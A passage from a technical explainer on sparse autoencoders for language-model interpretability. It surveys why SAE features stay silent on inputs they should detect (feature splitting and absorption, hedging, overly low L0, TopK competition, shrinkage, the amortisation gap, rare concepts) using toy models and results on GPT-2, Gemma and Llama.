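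How much features split depends on the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 features on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, and only four features fired, one for each arm. If a language model's activations each contained one concept at varying strength, splitting would stop at one feature per concept. But real activations mix many concepts, and every change in their proportions gives a new direction. With enough features allowed, there could be nearly as many features as tokens in the training text, each silent on almost all inputs.

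Real SAEs are nowhere near this limit. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on 300 million tokens, so one feature per token would take 300 million features, about 3,000 times as many as their widest SAE had. They also used the same sparsity penalty at every width, which makes it possible to see what the extra features did:

| Width | Active features per token (L0) | Reconstruction error |
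|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

L0 stays at about 43 while the width grows 32-fold and the error keeps falling. These SAEs are therefore not approaching one feature per ray, which would make L0 fall towards 1. The stitching experiments suggest that L0 holds steady because refinements reduce the number of active features by about as much as new features increase it.

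A standard encoder probably also slows splitting, because a feature that fires on one ray and stays silent on an almost parallel one must separate two nearly equal encoder products with one cut-off. Dorrell's proof doesn't account for this difficulty, and it doesn't cover TopK or JumpReLU.

The result also doesn't settle whether a true list of concepts exists. Peng and colleagues argue for such a list by comparing it with smaller sets of directions, whereas Dorrell's argument is about larger sets, so both could be right. If they are, an SAE that kept getting wider would eventually have more features than the true list has concepts, and its features would keep splitting.

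### When the pieces cover the concept

Chanin and colleagues don't think it is necessarily a problem when a feature for L splits into one for capitals and one for lowercase. Both are easy to identify, and anyone who wants to detect L can check whether either fires. The same is true of the pieces base64 splits into at 4,096 features. Each piece looks insensitive only when its label is too broad, as when the feature for capital L is labeled "L".

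Clean splits of this kind should not lower a feature's sensitivity in Tian and colleagues' test, which doesn't use labels. If all the example texts contain a lowercase "l", the new texts should too, and the feature should fire on them. So clean splitting alone does not explain why sensitivity fell as width grew, unless the model that wrote the new texts often left out the narrow pattern that the examples shared.

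Detecting a concept gets harder when its feature splits into many pieces. A 512-feature SAE that Anthropic trained in 2023 had features that seemed to fire on every instance of a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. Wider SAEs instead had many features for P in different contexts. Together these may still cover the concept fully, but none of them is a general P feature, so a detector would need a list of them, which nobody has compiled. The same may be true of brain science in Claude 3 Sonnet, where Anthropic looked for such a list and did not find one.

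Even all the pieces together can miss some inputs. In their first-letter tests, Chanin and colleagues used the k-sparse probe to identify features as pieces of a letter. On some tokens all of these features were silent, although an ordinary linear probe classified the letter correctly from the same activation.

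## Why does a general feature go silent when a more specific one fires?

When all the features for a letter are silent, a feature for a particular word often fires instead, as with "short", and adds the letter's direction along with the word's own. Chanin and colleagues found this pattern, called feature absorption, in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from public collections.

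Absorption makes a feature harder to describe than a clean split does. If a split produces a feature for capital L, that description predicts when the feature fires. After absorption, the S feature's description would have to be something like "starts with S, except in words whose own features already supply the letter". Nobody can apply that without knowing which other features the SAE has learned. The exceptions look arbitrary, but they arise because training rewards sparsity.

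### A toy model with a parent and a child

To study the cause, Chanin and colleagues built data from four true features, each a direction in a 50-dimensional space and perpendicular to the others. Each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and an activation is the sum of those present. One feature occurs in 25 per cent of inputs and the other three in 5 per cent each. They trained an SAE with exactly four features and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations.

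When the true features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Then the researchers changed one thing. One of the 5 per cent features now occurred only where the 25 per cent feature did, which made it the child and the more common one the parent. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly, but it treated the parent and child differently:

- The parent's feature kept the correct decoder direction but went silent whenever the child was present.
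- The child's feature fired whenever the child was present, but its decoder direction became the sum of the parent's and the child's.

The reconstruction is still correct. When only the parent is present, its own feature reconstructs it, and when both are present, the child's feature reconstructs both. But the parent's feature now fires on 20 per cent of inputs, while the parent is present in 25 per cent, so the feature's sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 1. Comparing its decoder direction with the true direction would still show a perfect match.

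The gap comes from the encoder. Let u be the parent's direction and v the child's, both of length 1. The SAE learns an encoder row for the parent's feature that points along u − v, the parent minus the child. Ignoring the bias, this row gives

parent alone: (u − v) · u = 1 − 0 = 1

parent and child: (u − v) · (u + v) = 1 − 1 = 0

So the child's presence cancels the evidence for the parent exactly, even though the parent is there at full strength.

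### What absorption saves

The two unrelated features cost the same either way, so they can be left out. If every decoder direction has length 1, the L1 penalties are:

| Input | Share of inputs | Penalty with both features intact | Penalty with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

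The 1.41 is √2 and reflects the same saving that favours combined features in splitting. Both solutions reconstruct every input exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is about 10 per cent smaller with absorption.

In this hierarchy, the child never occurs without the parent, so the child's feature can point along u + v and represent both without making the reconstruction less accurate. This lets the SAE activate one feature instead of two without needing any extra features. If the child sometimes occurred alone, a feature pointing along u + v would reconstruct those inputs badly, and the SAE would need another feature for them.

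Chanin and colleagues also prove that every step towards absorption lowers the loss. They use a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's feature | u − δv | u |
| Child's feature | v | v + δu |

On an input with both parent and child, the parent's feature has the value 1 − δ and the child's feature has the value 1. The decoder adds (1 − δ)u and v + δu, which gives u + v whatever δ is. The reconstruction error therefore stays at zero, while the average penalty is

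penalty = P(both) × (2 − δ) + P(parent alone)

This falls steadily as δ rises, as long as the child ever occurs. Full absorption is the cheapest solution in the family.

The saving in the proof is slightly too large, because the decoder direction v + δu is longer than 1 and the penalty ignores its length. For the toy data, the formula gives 0.25 at full absorption instead of 0.27. If the decoder direction must have length 1, the penalty on an input with both becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. So the conclusion holds, and gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, can reach full absorption without the penalty ever rising. The proof covers only this family of weights, with perpendicular directions and fixed strengths, but the toy SAE reached full absorption without being restricted to it.

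### When the data are less tidy

In a real model a concept's strength varies. Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a parent whose strength varied a little from input to input, and these were some of the results:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Value of parent's feature | Value of child's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
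| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's feature adds the two directions in a fixed proportion, so it can't adjust when the parent's strength changes. If its decoder direction has length 1, a value of 1.27 supplies about 0.78 of the parent's direction. The parent's feature adds the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent is at full strength and 0.12 when it is at 0.90. When the parent is at 0.75, the child's feature already supplies more than that, so the parent's feature goes silent.

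The researchers call this partial absorption. Because of it, a feature's value can be a poor measure of how strongly its concept is present. In the table, the parent's feature drops from 1.00 to 0.22 even though the parent doesn't change.

Absorption can also happen without a strict hierarchy. In another experiment, 5 per cent of the child's occurrences came without the parent. The parent's feature fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. The trade-off was a small error when the child occurred alone, because its feature then added about 0.3 of the absent parent.

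Absorption can also occur in an SAE without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features per input across a batch, on data with 12 true features. The parent occurred in 40 per cent of inputs, the child in 60 per cent of those, and each of the other ten in 15 per cent. With the average set to two active features per input, the SAE showed clear absorption.

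This happens because an average input contains 2.14 true features, slightly more than the SAE's budget of two, while with absorption the SAE needs only 1.90 active features. But the SAE could not have represented everything without some way of using fewer active features, so the experiment doesn't show how much a BatchTopK SAE absorbs when it has budget to spare.

### Why parent and child can't both stay intact

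Dorrell reaches the same conclusion without assuming perpendicular directions or fixed strengths. The argument uses the same condition on two features A and B that explained splitting:

1 − c ≤ (largest value of B where A is silent) / (average value of B over all inputs)

Again, c is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The condition compares the benefit of a small trade between the features with its drawback. Let A be "dog" and B be "labrador", each tracking its concept perfectly, and let ε be a very small number.

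1. On every input, lower the value of "dog" by ε times the value of "labrador". If m is the average value of "labrador", this saves εm in penalty.
2. To keep the reconstruction the same, add ε times the "dog" direction to the "labrador" direction. That makes the "labrador" direction longer by about εc. Bringing it back to length 1 means raising the feature's values by the same proportion, which costs εcm.

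The net saving is εm(1 − c), which is positive unless the two directions are identical. So the SAE can lower its loss by shifting a little of "dog" into "labrador", which means the intact pair is not an optimum. For perpendicular directions, this shift is the first step of Chanin's path from δ = 0 to δ = 1.

The trade is harder if "labrador" sometimes fires where "dog" is silent, because lowering "dog" there would make it negative, which the SAE does not allow. The SAE would have to raise "dog" on every input by ε times the largest value that "labrador" takes where "dog" is silent. The decoder's bias can cancel this increase in the reconstruction. The trade stops helping when the loss added by the increase is at least as large as the loss the trade otherwise removes, and rearranging that inequality gives the formula.

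In Chanin's toy model, the intact parent and child fail the condition because the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 0. After absorption, the child's feature has a value of √2 where the parent's is silent. This is 20 times its average of 0.05 × √2, so the right-hand side is 20. The left-hand side is 0.29, so the condition now holds. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". For example, "dog" comes to mean "a dog of a breed without its own feature".

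The condition does not determine how many exceptions there will be. Suppose "labrador" fires with equal strength on one token in a thousand. If "dog" misses just one of those tokens, the right-hand side is 1,000, while the left-hand side cannot exceed 2. An SAE could therefore satisfy the condition whether "dog" misses nearly every labrador or almost none.

This also limits what Dorrell's GPT-2 test can show. Lowering the frequency cut-off raised the number of pairs from 14 million to 77 million but still produced no violations. Absorption predicts this result, but an SAE with no general features would also pass the test.

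The test can fail, though. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from the wrong layer, 146 pairs broke the condition at layer 4, 22 at layer 6 and three at layer 10. Some pairs also broke it on French and German Wikipedia. One feature responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé", and on French text it fires so widely that some features for ordinary English grammar never fire without it. In the training data, one of those grammar features fired 2,129 times, and the foreign-word feature was silent on 2,115 of those times.

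An SAE learns when a general feature should stay silent from the feature hierarchies in its training data, and features can nest differently in new kinds of text. A list of the inputs that a feature misses on English web pages may therefore not apply to French or code.

### The word "short"

Gemma 2 2B can name the first letter of a word accurately, so spelling is a good task for finding absorption in a real model. Chanin and colleagues prompted it with a few worked examples, such as "tartan" with the first letter T, followed by a new word to complete in the same way. They recorded the activation at the new word's token, trained a probe for each letter on 80 per cent of the words and tested it on the rest.

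The "starts with S" feature that misses "short" is feature 6510 in a layer 3 Gemma Scope SAE (about 16,000 features, L0 of 59). Its F1 score is 0.81. Feature 1085 fires instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, and it supplies about as much of the S direction on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S words.

To test whether the model uses that contribution, the researchers measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced this margin by more than 6, while zeroing any other feature reduced it by less than 0.5.

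But feature 1085 also carries information about the word itself, and a model that has lost track of the word might fail to spell it for that reason. So the researchers ran the ablation again after taking the S component out of the feature's decoder direction. If d is the decoder direction and p is the probe's direction with length 1, what remains is

d′ = d − (d · p)p

Ablating everything the feature contributes except the S direction had no significant effect on the answer. Since d has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, the S component accounts for about 1.4 per cent of the squared length of d, yet nearly all of the effect of ablating the whole feature depended on it.

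This is strong evidence about "short" because it rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It also shows why absorbing features are hard to find by looking for near-duplicates. In most of the cases Chanin and colleagues detected, the absorbing feature had a similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. The similarity was 0.71 in the toy model, but there the child's feature only had to represent the parent and one other direction.

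Absorption may also make it harder to change what a model does. In another experiment, the researchers set the feature for a word's true first letter to zero and turned on the feature for a different letter. With the best SAEs this often changed the model's answer, but the edits worked completely on some words and did nothing on others. Absorption would explain the failures, since the "starts with S" feature is already silent on "short" and zeroing it changes nothing. The experiment didn't separate absorption from other reasons an edit might fail.

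### Sparser features miss more words

Chanin and colleagues then looked at the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, across every layer of the model. In each SAE, they took the feature whose encoder row best matched the probe for each letter. No SAE matched the probes' average F1 score.

Sparse (low-L0) SAEs had letter features with high precision and low recall, so these features seldom fired on the wrong letter but missed many words with the right one. SAEs with a high L0 had features with low precision and high recall. The average F1 score was best at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. The best L0 differed by letter, and features for rare letters such as Z scored best at the lowest L0, so these ranges are not general recommendations.

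Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose with L0 across features of all kinds. But low recall doesn't prove absorption, because a feature can miss a word when its threshold is too high or when stronger features crowd it out. In those cases, no other feature needs to supply the missing direction.

### Counting cases of absorption

To count absorption separately from other misses, Chanin and colleagues look for words that resemble the "short" case:

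1. Use k-sparse probes to find the main features for a letter, including any clean splits such as capital and lowercase L.
2. Find the words on which all of these features are silent although the ordinary probe identifies the letter correctly. If there are more than 200 for a letter, take a random sample of 200.
3. For each word, estimate how much ablating each active feature would reduce the model's margin for the correct letter. They use integrated gradients, a method that approximates many ablations at once.
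4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the runner-up.

The absorption rate is then

absorption rate = (words with absorption) / (words the probe classifies correctly)

The denominator includes words on which the main features fired normally, so a rate of 10 per cent would mean that absorption affects a tenth of all the words whose letter the probe can read, not a tenth of the words the main features missed.

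The researchers chose both thresholds after looking at examples. They report that any similarity threshold between 0 and 0.05 should work about equally well, as should any lead threshold between 0.5 and 3.0. In the "short" case the lead was above 5, so the exact lead threshold made no difference.

The method only works up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. At around layer 18 the model copies the letter information from the word's token to the last token of the prompt, where it produces the answer. After that, ablating features at the word's token hardly affects the answer, so the measured rate would fall to zero even if the SAE still had the same gaps.

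Within these layers, wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. The rate varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern from layer to layer. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs for Llama.

It makes sense that wider SAEs show more absorption, because they have more features for single words, and a letter can only be absorbed into a narrower feature that exists. It is less obvious why greater sparsity also increases absorption, since in the simplest toy model any sparsity penalty above zero favours full absorption. Partial absorption may explain this. When a concept's strength varies, the parent feature has to fire weakly to correct the reconstruction, and an SAE under more pressure to be sparse would be more likely to leave that feature off despite the error.

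Chanin and colleagues think their rate is probably an underestimate. They count a word only if the main features are completely silent and one other feature clearly dominates, so they miss partial absorption and cases where several features share the letter's direction.

### A score that includes partial absorption

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, changed the metric to include these cases. They dropped ablation and measured how much of the probe's direction each feature supplies. A feature's contribution is its value times the dot product of its decoder direction with the probe's direction. For each word, let M be the total contribution of the main letter features and O the total from other features with a positive contribution. The score for that word is

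absorption score = O / (O + M)

A word gets this score if the probe classifies it correctly but the main features supply less of the probe's direction than the activation contains. Otherwise it gets zero. The SAE's score is the average over all test words that the probe classifies correctly.

In the toy model with varying strengths, the parent's feature supplied 0.22 of the parent's direction and the child's feature supplied 0.78 when parent and child were both at full strength. Chanin's original count would not include this input because the parent's feature still fires, but the new score for it is 0.78.

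The new metric works at every layer because it does not depend on where the model later copies the information, but it no longer shows that the model uses the direction. It can also overcount absorption. The method allows for a minimum similarity to the probe and a limit on the number of absorbing features, but both are turned off in the benchmark settings that Karvonen and colleagues list, so any active feature that overlaps with the probe's direction by chance adds to O. A small positive score could reflect this overlap rather than absorption, so the score is more useful for comparing similar SAEs than for estimating how many words a feature misses.

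Karvonen's paper also illustrates absorption with a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95 per cent of S words and fails to fire on an arbitrary 5 per cent. These percentages are not measured rates.

The benchmark covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. On Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0 and more at greater width, as Chanin's team had. Absorption rose in every design as the width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The original ReLU design absorbed the most.

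All of these SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens regardless of width, so each feature in the wider ones had fewer examples to learn from, which could account for some of the decline. Automated interpretability scores generally rose over the same range of widths, so a researcher who chose an SAE by those scores would tend to pick one with more absorption.

### Do the results apply beyond first letters?

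The sparsity argument applies whenever one concept implies another and training rewards sparsity, so it isn't limited to spelling. Karvonen and colleagues give India and Asia, pig and mammal, and red and colour as further examples, but their score measures absorption only for first letters. Dorrell's GPT-2 test included features of every kind, but it can't measure how often the general ones have gaps.

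Tests on first letters could overestimate how much absorption happens with other concepts. A word's first letter never varies, and SAEs have many single-word features that can absorb the first-letter feature. Relations between meanings have more exceptions. For example, "Labrador" is also a region of Canada, so a feature for the word will sometimes fire on text that isn't about a dog. In the toy model, exceptions of this kind made absorption milder.

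Absorption can explain a silent "dog" feature only if the model's activation for "labrador" contains a separate "dog" direction. All labradors are dogs, but a model might not compute "dog" for every mention of a labrador. When it doesn't, the "dog" feature is silent because there is nothing to detect. The letter experiments avoid this problem by counting only words on which the probe finds the letter.

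Concepts often form chains longer than a single parent and child, and combining a longer chain into one feature reduces the L1 penalty more. A labrador, for example, is a dog, a mammal and an animal. If the model stored these four concepts as perpendicular directions of equal strength, four features that all fire would add 4 to the penalty, while one feature for all of them would add √4, or 2. That is a reduction of half, compared with about 30 per cent for a single parent and child. The general concepts at the top of such chains, which are often the ones people want to monitor, could lose inputs to the largest number of narrower features.

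Some of the brain-science feature's misses in Claude 3 Sonnet look like absorption, because another feature fired near the word "brain" instead. Confirming this would require showing that the other feature also supplies the general concept's direction, as feature 1085 does for S.

To test this for "dog", a researcher would need reliably labelled texts and a probe that detects the concept in them. They would then find tokens where the probe succeeds but the main dog features are silent, and measure whether a breed feature supplies the probe's direction there. To show that the model uses this direction, they would also need a task whose answer depends on recognising a dog, and would ablate the breed feature before and after removing its "dog" component. First letters are easier to test because the labels come from the spelling and the answer is a single token.

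An easier check, which needs no labels, is to compare a feature's encoder row with its decoder direction. Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption makes the two differ. In the toy model, the parent's encoder row is u − v and its decoder direction is u, so their cosine similarity is 0.71, whereas for an intact feature it is 1. If a parent lost inputs to eight perpendicular children in the same way, the similarity would fall to 1/√9, or 0.33. A low similarity could help researchers decide which features to examine first, but it doesn't prove absorption, because the two can also differ for other reasons, such as reducing interference from unrelated concepts.

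## Can the autoencoder's size, sparsity or threshold silence a feature?

Absorption requires a narrower feature that fires in place of the general one, but a feature can also miss an input when no narrower feature exists. The SAE may have too few features, allow too few of them to be active at once, set the threshold too high, or use too simple an encoder.

### Too few features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied SAEs that have fewer features than the data has true features. Their simplest SAE has a single feature, and the data has two true features, u and v, which are perpendicular and always have strength 1. Since u occurs in a quarter of inputs and v less often, the SAE should represent u and ignore v. Whether it does depends on how the two occur together:

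| Relation | How often v occurs with u | How often v occurs without u | What the SAE's feature learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | u |
| v is a child of u | 20% | never | u plus some v |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | u plus some v, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | u minus some v |

They call this mixing feature hedging. It lowers the reconstruction error, as they showed by plotting the loss of a one-feature SAE whose encoder row and decoder direction are the same. In one of their cases, u occurs alone in 30 per cent of inputs and together with its child v in 10 per cent. Let θ be the angle by which the feature's direction turns from u towards v. Ignoring biases, the average error is

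error = P(u alone) × sin²θ + P(both) × (1 − sin 2θ)

A feature that points exactly along u has θ = 0 and an error of 0.10, all from inputs where v is present but not represented. Turning the feature towards v slightly raises the error on inputs with u alone but lowers it on inputs with both. The total error is lowest when tan 2θ = 2 × P(both) / P(u alone), which gives θ ≈ 17 degrees and an error of 0.07. Chanin and colleagues found the minimum in the same place with and without an L1 penalty.

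Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. Hedging changes the encoder row and the decoder direction in the same way, while absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction intact. Widening the SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption. With a second feature, the SAE recovered both true features perfectly, whether they were correlated or anti-correlated. But when the true features are a parent and child, a second feature replaces hedging with absorption.

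Anti-correlation is most likely to silence a feature. Suppose the encoder row is 0.97u − 0.24v. The row gives 0.97 when u is present alone but only 0.73 when v is also present, so a threshold of 0.8 would let the feature respond to u alone but silence it when both are present. Positive mixing mainly causes false positives, because the feature responds slightly to v alone. A threshold high enough to prevent these would also silence the feature on faint instances of u.

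To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE, then trained it and an unextended copy on another 250 million tokens. If the old features had been carrying parts of the concepts that the new ones took over, the old features' decoder directions should lose those parts. The researchers measured how far the old directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement within a space spanned by random directions. The difference was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer than for wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 features, the widest they tried.

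The rise at small widths is convincing. The small remainder at 65,536 is weaker evidence, because random directions are an easy baseline to beat. Training noise may also move features along the directions in which activations vary most, and new features are likely to lie there too. In one example that fits the explanation well, the researchers added a single feature to an SAE with 8,192 features, and it came to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

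### Too few active features

An SAE with enough features can still mix them if its L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built data from 50 correlated true features, of which 11 were present in an average input. They trained SAEs with 50 features and three values of L0:

- With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every true feature.
- With an L0 of 18, it recovered many and mixed others.
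- With an L0 of 5, it mixed all of them.

Even perfect features would miss inputs at an L0 of 5. If 11 true features are present and only five SAE features can fire, at least six are missed, so overall recall can't exceed 45 per cent. Training also mixes the features, which lowers the error. An SAE built with the correct directions and limited to five active features had an error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed features. The common practice of comparing SAEs by their error at a fixed L0 would therefore favour the mixed features over the correct ones.

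The reason resembles hedging. Suppose the SAE's feature for true feature i fires, while true feature j is also present but its SAE feature wasn't selected. Turning the direction of i's SAE feature slightly towards j recovers some of what is missing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that a small enough turn always lowers the error, so the perfect SAE isn't even a local optimum.

By itself, the proof implies that i gains a positive share of j whatever their correlation. But in a smaller experiment with five true features, the share was negative for anti-correlated features and zero for uncorrelated ones. This is probably because the proof leaves out the decoder's bias. In the one-feature experiments on hedging, the bias learned to supply the missing true feature at its average strength. With that average already supplied, i's share of j depends on whether j is present more or less often than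 usual when i fires.

Negative shares could be common in language, where most topics rarely appear together. The researchers give the example of a French poetry feature that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Such a feature would respond less to a French poem about Harry Potter, and might not fire at all.

Starting training with too low an L0 can harm an SAE's features even if the L0 is corrected later. An SAE that started at an L0 of 2 and rose to the correct 11 still had many mixed features at the end, while one that started at 20 and came down to 11 recovered the true features.

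Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing. If many features contain a bit of the same concept, their decoder directions become more alike. In the toy data, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best on more than 100 probing tasks at roughly that L0. Most of the public SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100.

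This is good evidence that many public SAEs are too sparse, but an L0 of 200 isn't a precise target. In one Gemma layer, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of higher L0 values, and the researchers recommend the similarity measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low. The best L0 also varies by concept, and the first-letter features worked best at a lower one.

### Competition and cut-offs

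TopK can silence a feature without any mixing. Take an SAE with k = 2 and perpendicular decoder directions of length 1, and suppose a sentence about tax law gives these encoder sums:

| Feature | Tax sentence alone | After adding a remark about football |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.9 → fires | 0.9 → fires |
| Tax | 0.7 → fires | 0.7 → silent |
| Football | 0 → silent | 0.8 → fires |

Football takes the second of the SAE's two places. Dropping the smallest of the three values increases the squared error least, adding 0.7² = 0.49, while dropping football would add 0.8² = 0.64.

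After training a BatchTopK SAE, researchers usually replace the competition between features with one fixed threshold for all of them. A football feature then can't silence a tax feature by outcompeting it, but the threshold may be too high for some features and too low for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is why JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each feature, did better than BatchTopK SAEs on probing tasks when L0 was high.

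Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU thresholds with a penalty of λ for every active feature. If a feature's decoder direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to those of the other active features, activating it on a concept of strength z reduces the squared error by z² and adds λ to the penalty. This lowers the total loss only if z is above √λ, so a good threshold keeps the feature silent on weaker instances of the concept.

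An L1 penalty has a different effect. In the same situation the loss is (z − f)² + λf, which is smallest when the feature's value f is z − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Every value comes out too low by the same amount, which researchers call shrinkage. With λ = 0.4 for L1 and 0.36 for L0, the results are:

| Strength of the concept | Value under L1 | Value under L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
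| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Shrinkage silences only the faintest instances of a concept, but it can make others look like misses even though the feature still activates. The *SAGE* test described earlier counts a text only if it pushes the feature above half of its highest activation. Suppose shrinkage lowers the feature's activation on a text from 0.5 to 0.3 and its highest activation from 0.9 to 0.7. The text would have passed without shrinkage, because 0.5 is above 0.45, but it now fails, because 0.3 is below 0.35.

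*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces a related distortion to the ReLU, which uses one number both as the threshold for firing and as the zero point for measuring a feature's strength. If neighbouring concepts produce sums of up to 1, the SAE must subtract 1 to keep the feature silent when its own concept is absent. A real instance with a sum of 1.5 then gives only 0.5. JumpReLU sets the threshold separately from the zero point, so the same instance can keep its value of 1.5. A real instance with a sum of 0.9 is silent under both functions.

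In June 2024 Anthropic confirmed that TopK and Gated SAEs, both of which reduce shrinkage, reconstruct activations better than standard L1 SAEs at a similar L0. They also changed when features fire. At an L0 of about 37, nearly 5,000 features of the Gated SAE were active on more than one token in a thousand, compared with 360 in the standard SAE. People who rated 100 features without knowing which SAE they came from found no clear difference in quality. But the raters saw only texts that activated the features, so their ratings don't show whether features stayed silent on texts where they should have fired.

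### An encoder that can't weigh alternatives

An encoder computes each feature's sum separately, regardless of what the other features already account for. Sparse coding instead runs a new search for each activation, looking for a small set of features whose decoder directions rebuild it. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) studies how far the encoder's answer falls short of the best one. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap because the encoder applies one learned formula to every input instead of searching each time.

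The earlier example of three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart is enough to produce it. Suppose the first concept is present at strength 1, the second at 0.4 and the third not at all. Reading along each concept's own direction gives

first: 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

second: 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1

third: −0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.7

A ReLU sets the second reading to zero, so the feature stays silent even though its concept is present. A search would find the concept, because the true strengths of 1 and 0.4 are the only non-negative strengths that rebuild this activation from two or fewer of the directions.

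A different encoder row wouldn't help. The three directions add up to zero, so if a row's dot product with the second concept's direction is 1, its dot products with the other two must add up to −1. At least one of those is −0.5 or lower, so when that concept is at full strength and the second is at 0.4, the second concept's feature stays silent. A positive bias could make it fire, but then it would also fire when no concept is present.

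O'Neill and colleagues prove a general version that holds whenever there are more concepts than dimensions. For an encoder to be right about every concept alone, when one concept is present, its sums for all the others must be zero or less. For it to be right about every pair as well, no concept can affect another's sum. That requires as many dimensions as concepts, which the activation doesn't have.

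The proof requires exact values for every possible combination, so it shows that errors must exist but not how common they are. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier work found encoders that succeed on most inputs when the data follow suitable random distributions. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap depends on how well the encoder is trained as well as on its form.

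In one experiment, O'Neill and colleagues compared ways of estimating feature strengths, all using the correct decoder for 16 true features in eight dimensions, with three present at a time. A search in place of the encoder matched the true strengths best, and an encoder with one hidden layer scored almost 10 per cent higher than the standard one. Because the decoder was correct, the standard encoder caused the difference.

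Their test on GPT-2 small is harder to interpret. With a hidden layer in the encoder, the median score of the features' explanations rose from about 0.6 to 0.83. But each method learned its own decoder, so better decoder directions may explain some of the gain. The search method scored no higher than the ordinary SAE, which the researchers attributed to poor training. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. The explanation score also doesn't directly count the inputs a feature misses.

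### Concepts without a feature

Sometimes no feature fires because the SAE never learned one for that concept. In July 2024 Anthropic described an SAE with 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Claude's knowledge also covered the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, of which there must be at least a hundred per neighbourhood. By that estimate, a complete SAE would need at least 100 times as many features, and Anthropic warned that the rarest might be impossible to find in practice.

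An SAE is less likely to learn a feature for a rare concept because the feature would reduce error on few inputs. If nothing represents a concept of strength z that occurs in a fraction p of inputs, the average error rises by at most about p × z². The training data may also contain no examples of the concept. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, a sample of 500 million will more likely than not miss it.

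A researcher looking for a coffee-shop feature may then choose the neighbourhood feature and find that it often stays silent on inputs about coffee shops. The feature works correctly for neighbourhoods, and no change to its threshold would make it a coffee-shop detector.

Rare concepts also have little effect on other features. In the one-feature SAE, a child that occurred in 10 per cent of inputs turned the feature by 17 degrees. The same formula gives a turn of about 0.2 degrees for a child that occurs in only 0.1 per cent. Hedging therefore mostly affects common concepts that lack a feature, while the rarest ones end up almost entirely in the reconstruction error.

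### Telling the causes apart

These causes leave different traces. Suppose a probe detects a concept at a token where the expected feature is silent. The following tests can narrow down the reason, although none of these papers applied all of them to the same misses:

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Raise k without retraining | The feature fires, and its encoder sum hasn't changed | TopK competition |
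| Lower this feature's cut-off | The feature fires here and on other faint instances | Threshold too high |
| Refit the values of the active features, keeping the decoder fixed | Most values rise by a similar amount | L1 shrinkage |
| Search for the best set of features, keeping the decoder and the number of active features fixed | The feature becomes active and the error falls | Amortisation gap |
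| Run the same search | The feature stays silent, and a narrower feature supplies its direction | Absorption |
| Subtract an unrelated concept's direction from the activation | The feature fires, and its encoder and decoder both contain the negative of that direction | Hedging or a low L0 |
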